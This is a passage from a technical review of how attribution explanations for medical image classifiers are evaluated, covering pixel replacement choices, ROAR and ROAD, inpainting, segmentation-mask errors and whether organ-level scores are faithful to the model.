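| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
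| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.008 with black patches, which is within the margin of error, and by 0.176 with attention masking. Grad-CAM's score barely differs between the two, while the random score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches evidently lowered the model's confidence sharply wherever they were placed, so the test could hardly distinguish a good map from a random one. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance with black patches and clearly better with attention masking.

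The researchers also used an extreme value for "black". After standardising the intensities, they set it ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans. Masking with the scan's own minimum would also look black to a person, but it separated the methods from chance almost as well as attention masking did. A paper that reports only "black masking" therefore omits a detail that can determine the result.

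In Poolpol and colleagues' comparison of five methods, the replacement mainly changes the size of the gaps between methods and the order of near-ties. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Of the four methods in their table, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the top two places under every replacement, and HiResCAM is always last. The fifth method, GMAR, is hard to place because the paper gives its score under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another. The study covers one task and one transformer, which was right in 57% of test cases. Still, a deletion score means little unless it is reported with the random score under the same replacement.

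### ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified useful pixels no better than random selection. Only two methods that combine many noisy maps, VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad, did clearly better. Retraining means the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the network, but the new network may rely on different evidence from the one that needs explaining.

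Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the outline of the removed pixels can itself reveal the class. Their benchmark, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the outline harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and then adds a little noise.

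On small everyday photographs, the neighbour method made the results far more consistent. A good attribution method should rank well whether researchers remove the most important or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the rankings from these two orders was −0.01 with a constant replacement and retraining, and 0.61 with the neighbour method. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so ROAD skips retraining and needs less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

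### Filling the gap with healthy tissue

Averaging neighbours works for scattered pixels, but it leaves a smooth smear across a large gap. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with tissue that could plausibly have been there. Major, Lenis and colleagues applied it to mammograms in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020). They trained a network on healthy mammograms to fill small holes, then searched each image for the smallest region whose replacement would make the classifier call the image healthy. The altered image is called "counterfactual" because it shows how the breast might look without the disease.

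They first checked that inpainting alone had little effect on the classifier. The classifier separated mammograms with masses from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.89. Inpainting parts of the healthy images reduced the AUC to 0.88, while inpainting the masses reduced it to 0.83. This suggests that inpainting artefacts had little effect, but 0.83 is still far above chance. Either the classifier used evidence outside the masses or the inpainting left some evidence of the masses in place.

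Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, used inpainting to test attribution methods on microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer. Their generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, and they trained it only on normal tissue. Seven attribution methods marked the important areas of 100 tumour images. The software then replaced those areas step by step, starting with the most important, and recorded the classifier's tumour probability.

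After the last step, the inpainted images were much closer to the originals (0.22 on a measure of visual difference) than images filled with blurring (0.39), mean intensity (0.45) or black (0.56). Closeness to the original is an ambiguous goal, however, because a generator that redrew the tumour would score best. For the areas Grad-CAM highlighted, the area under the probability curve was 0.42 with mean intensity and 0.60 with inpainting, so the classifier lost confidence more slowly with inpainting. This is consistent with the grey areas disturbing the classifier, but it would also happen if some signs of cancer survived the inpainting.

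Afshar and colleagues then compared the resulting rankings with a reference ranking. Inpainting put five of the seven methods in the right place (71%), against three for the best alternative (42%). This advantage is less impressive than it looks, because all six replacements agreed with the reference on the best and worst methods. The other five methods had reference scores between 0.644 and 0.648, so their correct order was almost arbitrary. The reference ranking was also based on each map's overlap with the tumour outline, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

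Geiger and colleagues used a generated healthy version of the whole image, an approach closely related to inpainting, as the reference for integrated gradients. They argue that a reference image should contain no evidence of the disease, look like a real medical image and stay close to the patient's own image. On chest radiographs, 92% of the attribution fell outside the annotated disease with a black reference, compared with 85% with the best healthy version. The improvement was larger on pressure recordings of the oesophagus (85% to 72%) and smaller on brain MRI (65% to 60%).

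They decided not to use deletion tests as evidence of faithfulness after checking them with a map that set every score outside the annotated disease to zero. This map should have done well, but it did poorly on all three datasets. The classifier may have used information outside the annotations, or the replacement may have caused most of the fall in confidence. Their experiment could not separate the two explanations.

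Inpainting also depends on what the generator has learned to treat as healthy tissue. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a generator trained only on mammograms rated BI-RADS 1, the category radiologists use when they find nothing abnormal. "Healthy" then means similar to the breasts in those mammograms. If few of them were dense, the generator might replace a mass in a dense breast with fatty tissue, and the classifier's response would partly reflect the change in density. The rest of the image also affects what a generator draws. If an enlarged heart is removed from a chest X-ray that also shows congested lungs, the generator may draw another enlarged heart.

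### Why whole organs are harder

Anatomical units make all these problems worse because they are large. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 0.71 with scattered pixels and 0.28 with rectangles, although neither method used any knowledge of the network. The paper also reports that smoothing an attribution map improved its ROAR or ROAD score in at least 74 of 81 comparisons. Whole organs are large connected regions, so they can look important in a removal test partly because of their shape. Computing Shapley values adds another difficulty because it requires images in which most organs are missing at once.

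An organ also cannot plausibly be absent. Every real chest film shows a heart, so the software has to choose between an impossible patient and a different heart. In the invented case, suppose that the earlier logit of 0.6 came from filling the heart with mean grey. Other replacements might give these results:

| What replaces the heart | Logit | Fall from 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grey | 0.6 | 1.2 |
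| Lung tissue | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Black | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| A heart of normal size | −1.0 | 2.8 |

Replacing the heart with a normal one lowers the model's score the most because a normal heart is evidence against the label, whereas removing the heart only takes evidence away. The heart's measured importance therefore depends on what the film is compared with, so the researcher needs to state the comparison.

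Realistic replacements do not always work better than simple ones. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, removed anatomical regions from radiographs and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. They then compared the region that had the largest effect to an expert's box around the finding. The average overlap was 37.9% when they blacked out a rectangle around each region and 32.3% when an image-editing model, RadEdit, redrew it. RadEdit's lower score is surprising because they had kept only cases in which a RadEdit change to the expert's box reversed the model's answer. One possible reason is that an editor restores some of the evidence when it redraws a whole organ.

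Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere as a control, similar to a sham edit, and the probability of the answer fell far less. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a stricter version on 452 radiographs, with one control box in a distant corner and another at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The researchers had to shift the mirrored box in 119 cases to keep it off the finding. In 11 more, the box was too large to fit, so they put it in the corner instead.

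On the hypothetical chest X-ray, a heart-sized patch placed elsewhere would cover much of a lung, which is also evidence. Instead of comparing the heart with such a patch, researchers can repeat the measurement with two very different replacements, such as mean grey and inpainted tissue. If the heart outranks the lungs under both, the replacement is less likely to have caused the ranking.

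## What happens when the segmentation is wrong?

So far, we have scored the heart on the assumption that the heart mask covers it. In practice, a segmentation model draws the mask, and its mistakes carry over into the explanation. The classifier doesn't use the mask, so if the mask is wrong, the invented film still gets a logit of 1.8 and a probability of 0.86, and only the reasons shown with them change.

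Mask errors are hard to detect from the scores. The Shapley values for the heart, the lungs and everything else add up to 1.8 wherever the software draws the borders, because a pixel left out of one unit is counted in another.

### Shifted boundaries

Suppose a heart is 14.0 cm wide in a chest 27.5 cm wide, and the segmentation model misjudges the heart's width by 0.5 cm. The cardiothoracic ratio becomes either 14.5 / 27.5 = 0.53 or 13.5 / 27.5 = 0.49, so a rule with a threshold of 0.50 would classify the heart as enlarged in the first case and normal in the second. The error barely lowers the Dice score, which is still 0.98 for a mask of the correct height narrowed evenly to 13.5 cm.

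The same boundary error costs a small structure far more. Trimming one pixel from every side of a 100 × 100 square leaves 98 × 98 pixels, and trimming a 10 × 10 square leaves 8 × 8:

2 × 98² / (100² + 98²) = 0.98

2 × 8² / (10² + 8²) = 0.78

A segmentation error can erase a blood vessel two pixels wide. RetSAM, the retinal model in *A General Model for Retinal Segmentation and Quantification*, averaged only 34.7% on clDice, which measures how well a mask preserves the vessels' centre lines, although it did much better than a strong competing model. Gaps in the mask affect any measurement that depends on how the vessels branch.

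In a removal test, a shifted boundary moves evidence from one unit to its neighbour. Suppose the network that output 0.86 relies on the heart's borders and the mask is slightly too narrow. Hiding the "heart" leaves a thin rim of real heart visible on each side, so the logit might fall to 1.1 instead of 0.6. The heart's score would then be 0.7 instead of 1.2, below the lungs' 0.8. The lungs' score may also rise, because the rim now counts as lung.

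### Automated heart measurements

Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection Using Deep Learning Approach*, tested how often automated cardiothoracic ratio measurements are good enough to use. They trained a U-Net, a common design for medical segmentation, on 331 heart masks and 383 lung masks. Software then measured the heart's width between the outermost pixels of the heart mask, and the chest's width between those of the lung mask. Radiologists checked 1,022 chest X-rays and accepted the measurements for 782 (76.5%) without adjustment. The failures shown in the paper came from bad heart masks.

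The 76.5% figure is a poor guide to current software because it dates from 2020 and comes from a model trained on fewer than 400 films. It may have overstated the model's performance even then, because the experts had excluded films on which they could not judge the heart's size, and some of the training masks came from the same two collections as the test films.

The distribution of the ratios matters more today, because many films are so close to the threshold that small errors in width can change many diagnoses. Chamveha and colleagues also ran the software on 6,004 films. Among those labelled as having no enlarged heart, 46% in one collection and 52% in the other had a ratio between 0.45 and 0.55. In more than 80% of the cases where the software called a heart enlarged and the label did not, the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6.

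Bad masks do not explain all of these disagreements. Even when the radiologists had accepted a film's measurements, the ratio contradicted the label in 14% of cases in one collection and 32% in the other, so many labels were probably wrong. The 6,004 films were also front-to-back views, for which *CARE-X* uses a threshold of 0.55.

### Diseased tissue outside the mask

Healthy lung is dark on a CT scan because it is full of air. In a consolidation, fluid or cells fill the air spaces, and the lung looks as dense as muscle. *LungMend* (2026) reports that R231, the most widely used lung segmentation model, still fails on consolidated lung in patients with severe tuberculosis, although its 231 training scans included consolidations. R231 leaves out large connected regions and erodes the mask along the chest wall. Its masks also don't line up from slice to slice, because it processes each slice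 separately.

Radiographs have a similar problem. *CXR-Net* (2021) reports that predicted lung masks tend to exclude diseased tissue. Even for healthy lungs, standard masks leave out the parts that other structures obscure, according to *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024). In the invented film, evidence from the lung behind the heart would therefore count towards the heart.

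A lung mask that omits diseased tissue can make a sound model look faulty. Suppose a pneumonia classifier correctly relies on a consolidation that the mask leaves out. Hiding the masked region covers only healthy tissue and barely changes the pneumonia logit, while hiding everything outside the mask removes the consolidation and sharply lowers the logit. A clinician would conclude that the model depends on something outside the lungs and might suspect a shortcut. Masks are most likely to omit diseased tissue in the sickest patients.

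The Dice score for a whole organ can stay high even when the mask leaves out a tumour. If the lungs hold 5,000 ml and an otherwise perfect mask omits a tumour 3 cm across, about 14 ml, the score is still 0.999. For this reason, *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem* (2020) also measures how much of each tumour the lung mask covers. The paper attributes failures more to a lack of variety in the training scans than to the design of the network.

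Tools can also disagree about what an organ includes. *Transplant-Ready?* (2025) compares three public lung segmentation models on lung transplant candidates, and its reference masks include any fluid around the lungs. Two of the models also count such fluid and tumours as lung, but it is not specified whether the third does. A score for "the lungs" may therefore cover different tissue depending on the software.

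Cameras and annotation habits differ between hospitals. Without retraining on data from new hospitals, RetSAM segmented the optic cup, the hollow in the optic disc, less accurately, probably because annotators place its border differently. The cup-to-disc ratio depends on where they draw that border. On ultra-widefield photographs, which show more of the retina, RetSAM can miss fine vessels at the edges because the software has to shrink the image.

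Segmentation is harder still on tissue slides, even without a change of hospital. PathSegmentor, the model in *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language*, had an overall Dice score of 0.67 on held-out images from the 16 datasets that supplied its training data, and 0.44 on one of those datasets, which has eight cell types. If the predicted and true masks are the same size, a score of 0.67 means that a third of the predicted pixels fall outside the true mask. The importance scores for tissue structures described earlier were calculated using this model's masks, so blurring "tumour tissue" probably blurred some of its surroundings too.

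### Missing and mislabelled structures

If the segmentation model misses a structure completely, evidence from that structure counts towards "everything else". If a method tests only organs, as Alzubaidi and colleagues' selective occlusion does, a missed organ gets no score.

Segmentation models can also make the opposite error and mark an organ that is absent. *Beyond Masks* (2026) notes that a segmentation model has no built-in way to declare an organ absent, and shows a plausible mask for an organ that does not appear in the reference annotation. An explanation could therefore include a score for the spleen in a patient whose spleen has been removed.

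Software can also outline a real structure and give it the wrong name. If it swaps the left and right lungs, the changes in the logit are measured correctly but listed under the wrong lung. A deletion test would not catch this, because it removes the same pixels whatever their label. Confusion between neighbouring structures is more common than a complete swap. *Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis* (2026) examines how models based on Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation system, handle scans of bulges in the body's main artery. The models scored well on easy slices but elsewhere marked neighbouring vessels and calcium deposits, and their masks changed abruptly between slices.

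### Outlines that reveal the diagnosis

Even a perfect mask can give a misleading result. When software blacks out an enlarged heart, it leaves a black gap 14 cm wide, and a network could still judge the heart's size from the gap. The logit would then fall too little, and the heart would look less important to the prediction than it is.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that the outline of a masked region can still reveal the object in everyday photographs. For objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses, filling the region with black or grey lowered accuracy much less than a technique designed to hide the outline. Covering the object with a rectangle would hide its shape, but it would also hide neighbouring parts of the image, and the network may associate rectangles with another class, such as boxes. Rong and colleagues add that the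 leak is worst when the mask can be fully recovered from the altered image, as can happen with a uniform black fill.

Outlines carry a great deal of information about heart disease. Singh (2026), in *Which Anatomy Matters Under Limited Labels?*, used cardiac MRI scans of 100 people in five equal groups, four with different heart conditions and one healthy. Classifiers given only measurements of the shapes of the two ventricles and the heart muscle reached a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where chance is 0.20. A small image network trained on the scans reached 0.41, though 100 people are very few for training such a network.

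### How much the choice of segments matters

LIME and similar methods use automatic segments, which cannot be anatomically wrong but can still be badly drawn. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, broke several of these methods into steps to find out which step matters most. They tested more than 300 combinations of segments, ways of choosing which segments to hide, and formulas for turning the results into scores, using 1,000 everyday photographs and three convolutional networks.

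Their measure hides the pixels of an image in two orders, least influential first and most influential first, and compares how much of the network's confidence remains. A larger difference, in percentage points, means a better explanation. The segments were either squares in a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 superpixels that follow colour borders. Smoothing gives each pixel a weighted average of the scores of nearby segments, so scores change gradually across a border.

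| Segments and scores | LIME formula | SHAP formula | RISE formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per segment | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Superpixels, one score per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Changing the formula moved the result by at most 1.4 points, while changing both the segments and the smoothing moved it by about 3 to 4. A study that runs LIME and SHAP with different default segments may therefore be comparing the segments rather than the formulas. The number of altered images had a larger effect. With random hiding, the LIME formula scored 6.8 with 50 altered images and 25.8 with several thousand. These results come from photographs and automatic segments, so they give little indication of how precise an organ mask has to be.

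Two medical studies also kept the classifier fixed and changed the segments. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) explained a network that detects malaria in blood cells. On 85 correctly classified infected cells, they measured the overlap between LIME's top segment and a hand-marked region as their shared area divided by their combined area. The overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default superpixels and 0.98 with the best alternative. They had tuned the alternatives to maximise this overlap, which measures plausibility, so the 0.98 does not show that the explanation was faithful.

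Chowdhury and Dubey (*MOXIE*, 2026) divided images of blood cells and skin lesions into about 100 segments in four different ways. They gave an explanation a higher score if a smaller share of the segments was enough to preserve the classifier's confidence. On the 12 skin images that remained after they excluded predictions of harmless moles, LIME's average score ranged from 0.26 to 0.50 depending on the segmentation. The best-scoring segmentation had segments of uneven size, so an explanation with few segments could still cover much of the image. Chowdhury and Dubey conclude that counting segments can be misleading.

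Segmentation models trained on large image collections give LIME better-shaped pieces. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaced LIME's superpixels with segments from Segment Anything and tested them on 100 photographs. Hiding the highlighted segments changed the network's answer in 72 cases, compared with 33 to 44 for four older kinds of superpixel. The new explanations covered slightly more of the image, which would account for part of the gain. When only the highlighted segments remained visible, the new method did no better than the best of the old ones (77 cases against 79).

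In Knab and colleagues' user study, 87 online workers judged photographs of familiar things and rated the new explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best. The researchers caution that the method may do worse than ordinary superpixels where identifying the features takes specialist knowledge, as it usually does in medicine.

### Few direct tests on medical images

The most informative experiment would be to deliberately damage an anatomical mask, rerun the explanation and record how the scores change. Researchers have rarely done this for medical classifiers, and the closest studies measure something else.

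When Singh slightly shrank and enlarged the heart masks, the classifiers' accuracy stayed about the same. He also reported which shape measurements mattered most, but did not repeat that analysis with the altered masks. Explanations can change even when accuracy doesn't, because a classifier can make up for one distorted measurement with another. *Anatomy-XNet* (2021) describes several classifiers guided by lung and heart masks. All of them performed worse with poorer masks, and some declined more than others, but this comparison also measured performance rather than explanations.

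*Segmentation variability and radiomics stability for predicting Triple-Negative Breast Cancer subtype* (2025), a breast MRI study, came closer. It used SHAP to select the most influential measurements from hand-drawn tumour masks, then tested how much their values varied between masks. This shows whether the measurements are reproducible, but not whether SHAP would have selected the same ones from a different mask.

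*Midsagittal Corpus Callosum Parameterization* (2026) describes a method for measuring the band of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. To check how much the measurements depended on the mask, the researchers removed a layer of pixels from each mask, added one, and swapped in masks from a different program, keeping all other settings fixed. They also compared masks before and after manual correction. Making the same four changes to the heart mask in a removal test would show how much the test's score of 1.2 depends on the mask.

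### Estimating mask quality without a reference

A hospital has no correct mask for a new film, so it cannot calculate a Dice score directly. *CheXmask* (2023), a large collection of automatic masks for chest radiographs, estimates the score by reverse classification accuracy:

1. Train a new segmentation model on the one film, treating its predicted mask as correct.
2. Apply this model to reference films that have known masks.
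3. Calculate the Dice scores on the reference films and use their average or maximum as the estimate.

A model that learned from a bad mask should do badly on the reference films. But a poor result does not necessarily mean the mask is bad, since a correct mask of a very unusual chest might also produce a poor model.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* follows the recommendation to discard masks with an estimate below 0.7, and 98.8% of 21,834 masks passed. That cut-off is reasonable for finding the rough area of the chest, but it would be far too loose for calculating a ratio. In the invented case, a heart mask of the right height but only 7.5 cm wide would have a Dice score of 0.7.

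For radiographs from the three other hospitals, Stanford and two in Hanoi, the researchers used a plausibility check. A mask passed if it contained a heart and two lungs, the lungs lay side by side, and they filled between 10% and 70% of the image. Of 3,720 masks, one failed. This check catches missing organs but not a heart mask that is 0.5 cm too narrow.

They also widened the region around the lungs and heart, because fluid collects in the recesses at the lower edges of the lungs, where a tight outline would cut it off. On average, the widened region contained 99% of the area radiologists had marked as abnormal on the Stanford films. The wider region can be used to check whether evidence lies in the chest, but not to measure the heart or separate it from the lungs.

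### Repeating the explanation over several masks

Software can also draw several plausible masks and repeat the calculation with each. Suppose five masks give heart widths of 13.6, 13.9, 14.0, 14.3 and 14.6 cm. The ratios range from 0.49 to 0.53, and four of the five exceed 0.50. A report could then state "0.51, range 0.49 to 0.53, above the threshold with four of five masks", so the clinician can see that the rule is inconclusive for this case.

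The same applies to region scores. If the heart's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 across the five masks and the lungs' score from 0.7 to 0.9, the explanation should not rank the heart above the lungs.

*Radiomic Feature Stability Analysis based on Probabilistic Segmentations* (Haarburger, Schock and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to find which image measurements depend on the exact mask. Simple statistics of pixel values were fairly stable, but some texture measures were much less so. The variation between masks also affected a model that predicts survival in lung cancer. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) similarly combines LIME explanations from several segmentations of the same tissue image.

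Repetition helps only if the masks make different mistakes. If one model cannot recognise a consolidation, all five of its masks will leave it out, and the narrow range of scores will make the result seem more reliable than it is. Masks from different models, or deliberately enlarged masks, give a better test. *LungMend* corrects masks with a generative model that has learned the shapes of healthy lungs and ignores pixel intensities, which mislead the original segmentation. It may fail when disease has actually shrunk a lung, because the model could replace the true outline with a healthy one.

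A clinician can also check the mask directly. Chamveha and colleagues propose drawing the measurement points on the film so that a radiologist can confirm them immediately. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user outline a skin lesion by hand before LIME runs, because automatic superpixels depend on image noise and sharp edges. Checking the two widths used to calculate a ratio takes seconds, but nobody can inspect every outline on a three-dimensional scan with dozens of structures.

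## Are anatomical explanations less faithful to the model?

Even with a perfect heart mask, a single score for the heart may describe a classifier poorly, because nothing in its training tells it where the heart ends. Brioso and colleagues concluded from their CT study that organ-based explanations are easier to interpret but often less faithful. The argument for such a trade-off has three steps:

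1. A network's internal features need not follow organ borders.
2. An anatomical explanation gives every pixel of an organ the same score.
3. It therefore loses detail that smaller units would keep, which makes it less faithful.

### Do networks follow organ borders?

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, examined the concepts that large image models use internally. They passed 909,873 CT and MRI slices through two models and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting internal values. This network rewrites the values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. A language model then described what the slices that most strongly activated a feature had in common.

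The descriptions covered anatomy, scan type, imaging plane and patient demographics. One of the models had no feature specific to abdominal CT, and using its features to search for abdominal CT scans returned chest images. The study shows that a model can sort images by categories other than organs. It cannot show whether a diagnostic classifier's features stop at an organ's edge, because the features describe whole slices and neither model is a diagnostic classifier (one is biomedical and the other general-purpose).

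Evidence for one organ can also lie in another. In *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) studied a network that outlines 16 structures on chest CT and added up its attribution scores within each structure. The network relied mostly on the ribs to outline the ribs, but it drew heavily on the heart and lungs to outline the pulmonary vein. For the lungs, nearly all of the scores lay outside them.

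Organ scores can show this kind of dependence, for example by giving the heart a high score in an explanation of the vein. They do worse when the evidence is a border between organs. If the network that produced the 0.86 responds to the edge between the heart and the left lung, hiding either organ destroys that edge, and neither organ's score shows that the edge mattered.

### When smaller units are less faithful

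An organ score is by definition constant inside the organ, so it loses detail. Suppose the heart's score of 0.9 comes from 0.7 at the left border, 0.4 at the right border and −0.2 in the centre, with effects that add up. Someone who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell that the centre counted against an enlarged heart. If the three parts are equally large, an explanation with three scores also does better in a deletion test, because removing the left border first lowers the logit by 0.7, while removing a random third of the heart lowers it by 0.3 on average.

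The finer scores are more faithful here only because the effects add up. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved that one score per feature must leave an error when the network needs certain features in combination. Their measure of error shows the network a subset of the features and compares the change in its output with the sum of the scores for the units that are completely visible. It then adds up the differences over all subsets. Suppose a network raises the logit by 1.2 only if both heart borders are visible:

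| Visible | Rise in the logit | Sum of scores, 0.6 per border | Sum of scores, 1.2 for the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left border only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Right border only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both borders | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Total error** | | **1.2** | **0** |

No other pair of scores *a* and *b* for the borders does better, because |*a*| + |*b*| + |1.2 − *a* − *b*| is never below 1.2. The single score for the heart has no error because the unit matches what the network combines. If the network needed the left heart border and the strip of lung beside it, the matching unit would contain both, and separate scores for the heart and the lungs would be wrong. You et al. proved their result for networks that predict by summing scores, but the arithmetic applies to any explanation that adds scores up.

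Grouping pixels can also remove noise. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, averaged gradient maps within superpixels on everyday photographs. This made the maps from two networks trained on different data much more similar, with little loss of faithfulness. For plain gradients on 200 photographs, the deletion score was 13.8% with superpixels and 14.0% with single pixels, where lower is better. The same number of square patches scored 21.4%, so grouping along visible borders helped.

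But very large superpixels reduced stability and faithfulness. The best results came from dividing a photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels, and an explanation with nine organs is over a hundred times coarser. Gong and colleagues also point out that stability across networks matters less for debugging, where the explanation should describe one network, including the quirks of its training.

### The CT study by Brioso and colleagues

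Brioso and colleagues compared ways of dividing a scan into units to explain a network used in planning radiotherapy. They trained nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network, to outline the lymph nodes and spleen as treatment targets, using whole-body CT scans of 32 patients with blood cancers. They then explained its output on scans of eight other patients, using KernelSHAP to score three kinds of unit: about nine whole organs, several hundred regular blocks, and several hundred blocks cut along organ borders.

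To test the scores, they removed the units one by one in two orders, from most to least important and from least to most important. After each removal they measured how much of the network's original output remained. If the scores are right, the output should collapse early in one order and late in the other. The measure of faithfulness is the average gap between the two curves:

gap = (1 / *K*) Σ [*s*ₗ(*k*) − *s*ₘ(*k*)]

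*K* is the number of units, and *s*ₗ(*k*) and *s*ₘ(*k*) are the output scores after removing the *k* least important and the *k* most important units, respectively. To normalise the gap, the output score was rescaled to 1 for the complete scan and 0 when every unit is removed.

| Output score | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut along organ borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
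| Support for the original outline (true positives) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| False positives | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

With the Dice score as the output, regular blocks did best and whole organs worst, as expected from the trade-off argument. With false positives as the output, blocks cut along organ borders did best and regular blocks worst. In the paper's formula, false positives are voxels that the network adds to its own outline after units have been removed, not mistakes that a radiologist would mark. Different parts of the same organ sometimes had opposite effects on the false positives, which a single score for the whole organ would not show.

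The researchers call comparisons between the units "not entirely fair", mainly because a regular block can contain the target itself. If a block covers the lymph nodes that the network is outlining, replacing it with air leaves nothing to outline, and the Dice score falls at once. The resulting gap is large but shows only that the network needs to see lymph nodes to find them. Someone checking the network would rather know which surrounding structures influenced it.

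The regular blocks also cover tissue that belongs to no named organ, which both kinds of organ-based unit leave out. A second measure, the average fall in the Dice score when the most important units are removed first, gives an estimate of this effect. For whole organs, the fall was 0.20 before rescaling and 0.77 after, which suggests that removing every organ lowered the Dice score by only about a quarter. For regular blocks, it was 0.99 both before and after, so removing all of them eliminated nearly the entire score.

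About three quarters of the network's output therefore remained after all the named organs were removed, probably because lymph nodes lie in the tissue between them. Rescaling hides this because it sets the score to 0 once all the units are removed, however much output remains. This is a more serious problem for the organ scores than their lower gap, because they rank the organs without showing that most of the evidence was elsewhere. Adding a unit for everything outside the named organs would have shown this.

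The number of units also limits the gap. The two curves always meet at the last step, when nothing is left, so that step adds nothing to the average. With nine units, the normalised gap can reach at most 8/9, or 0.89, if the scores stay between 0 and 1. With several hundred blocks, it can come close to 1. This limit explains only part of the difference between 0.59 and 0.84.

The researchers describe the trends as preliminary because the test set had only eight scans. The trade-off also assumes that organ scores are easier to interpret, but no clinicians took part, so this rests on the researchers' own judgement.

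### Comparing units of different sizes

Other researchers have found the same problem with deletion tests. *LCE* (2024), a study of breast ultrasound, found that insertion and deletion tests could not reasonably score a method whose units varied in number and size. One explanation got the best result because its first few units showed almost the whole image. The researchers therefore added weights to both tests. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which divides brain scans by an atlas, warns that large regions can dominate a ranking and suggests adjusting for their area.

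Dividing by area would help when the score is a sum over pixels, but it cannot make the deletion tests equivalent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats a deletion score as testing whether an explanation's ranking agrees with the model's behaviour under the corresponding perturbations. Removing an organ and removing a block are different perturbations, so their scores measure different things. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) discusses a related problem in comparing models. A model that relies on few features changes its output after fewer removals, which can make its explanations look better than they are.

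A fairer test applies the same perturbations to every explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues came close to this by removing random sets of voxels and correlating the fall in the network's output with the scores. They compared KernelSHAP on segmented structures, KernelSHAP on about 64 cubes, and plain gradients for single voxels:

| Scores for | Faithfulness, 32 public scans | Faithfulness, 127 hospital scans | Change after adding slight noise, public scans | Time per explanation, public scans |
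|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented structures | 0.158 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 14 minutes |
| Cubes | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 71 minutes |
| Single voxels (gradients) | 0.383 | 0.411 | 1.13 | 12 seconds |

Here the anatomical structures scored higher than the cubes, the reverse of what Brioso and colleagues found with Dice. Neither result is decisive. On the public scans, structures scored only 0.12 higher than cubes on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.21. The cubes were also 128 voxels wide, about 19 cm at the study's resolution, so one cube could cut through several organs.

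The gradients were clearly the most faithful by this measure, which supports the trade-off argument. They were also the least stable, and the test favours them because they score scattered voxels. KernelSHAP measured the effect of removing a whole structure, which may not predict the effect of removing randomly scattered voxels.

### Exact at its own scale

A clinician who asks whether the network needs the heart can find out by hiding the whole heart and measuring the effect, and finer scores would not improve the answer. Using few units also makes the answer more reliable, because software can test every combination of nine organs but only a sample of the combinations of several hundred blocks.

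But Shapley values also depend on how the researcher divides the image. In the earlier example, splitting the heart into its two borders lowered the lungs' value from 0.6 to 0.4. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, for payments to people who supply training data. If one supplier splits its data among several shell companies, the other suppliers' values fall even though their data haven't changed.

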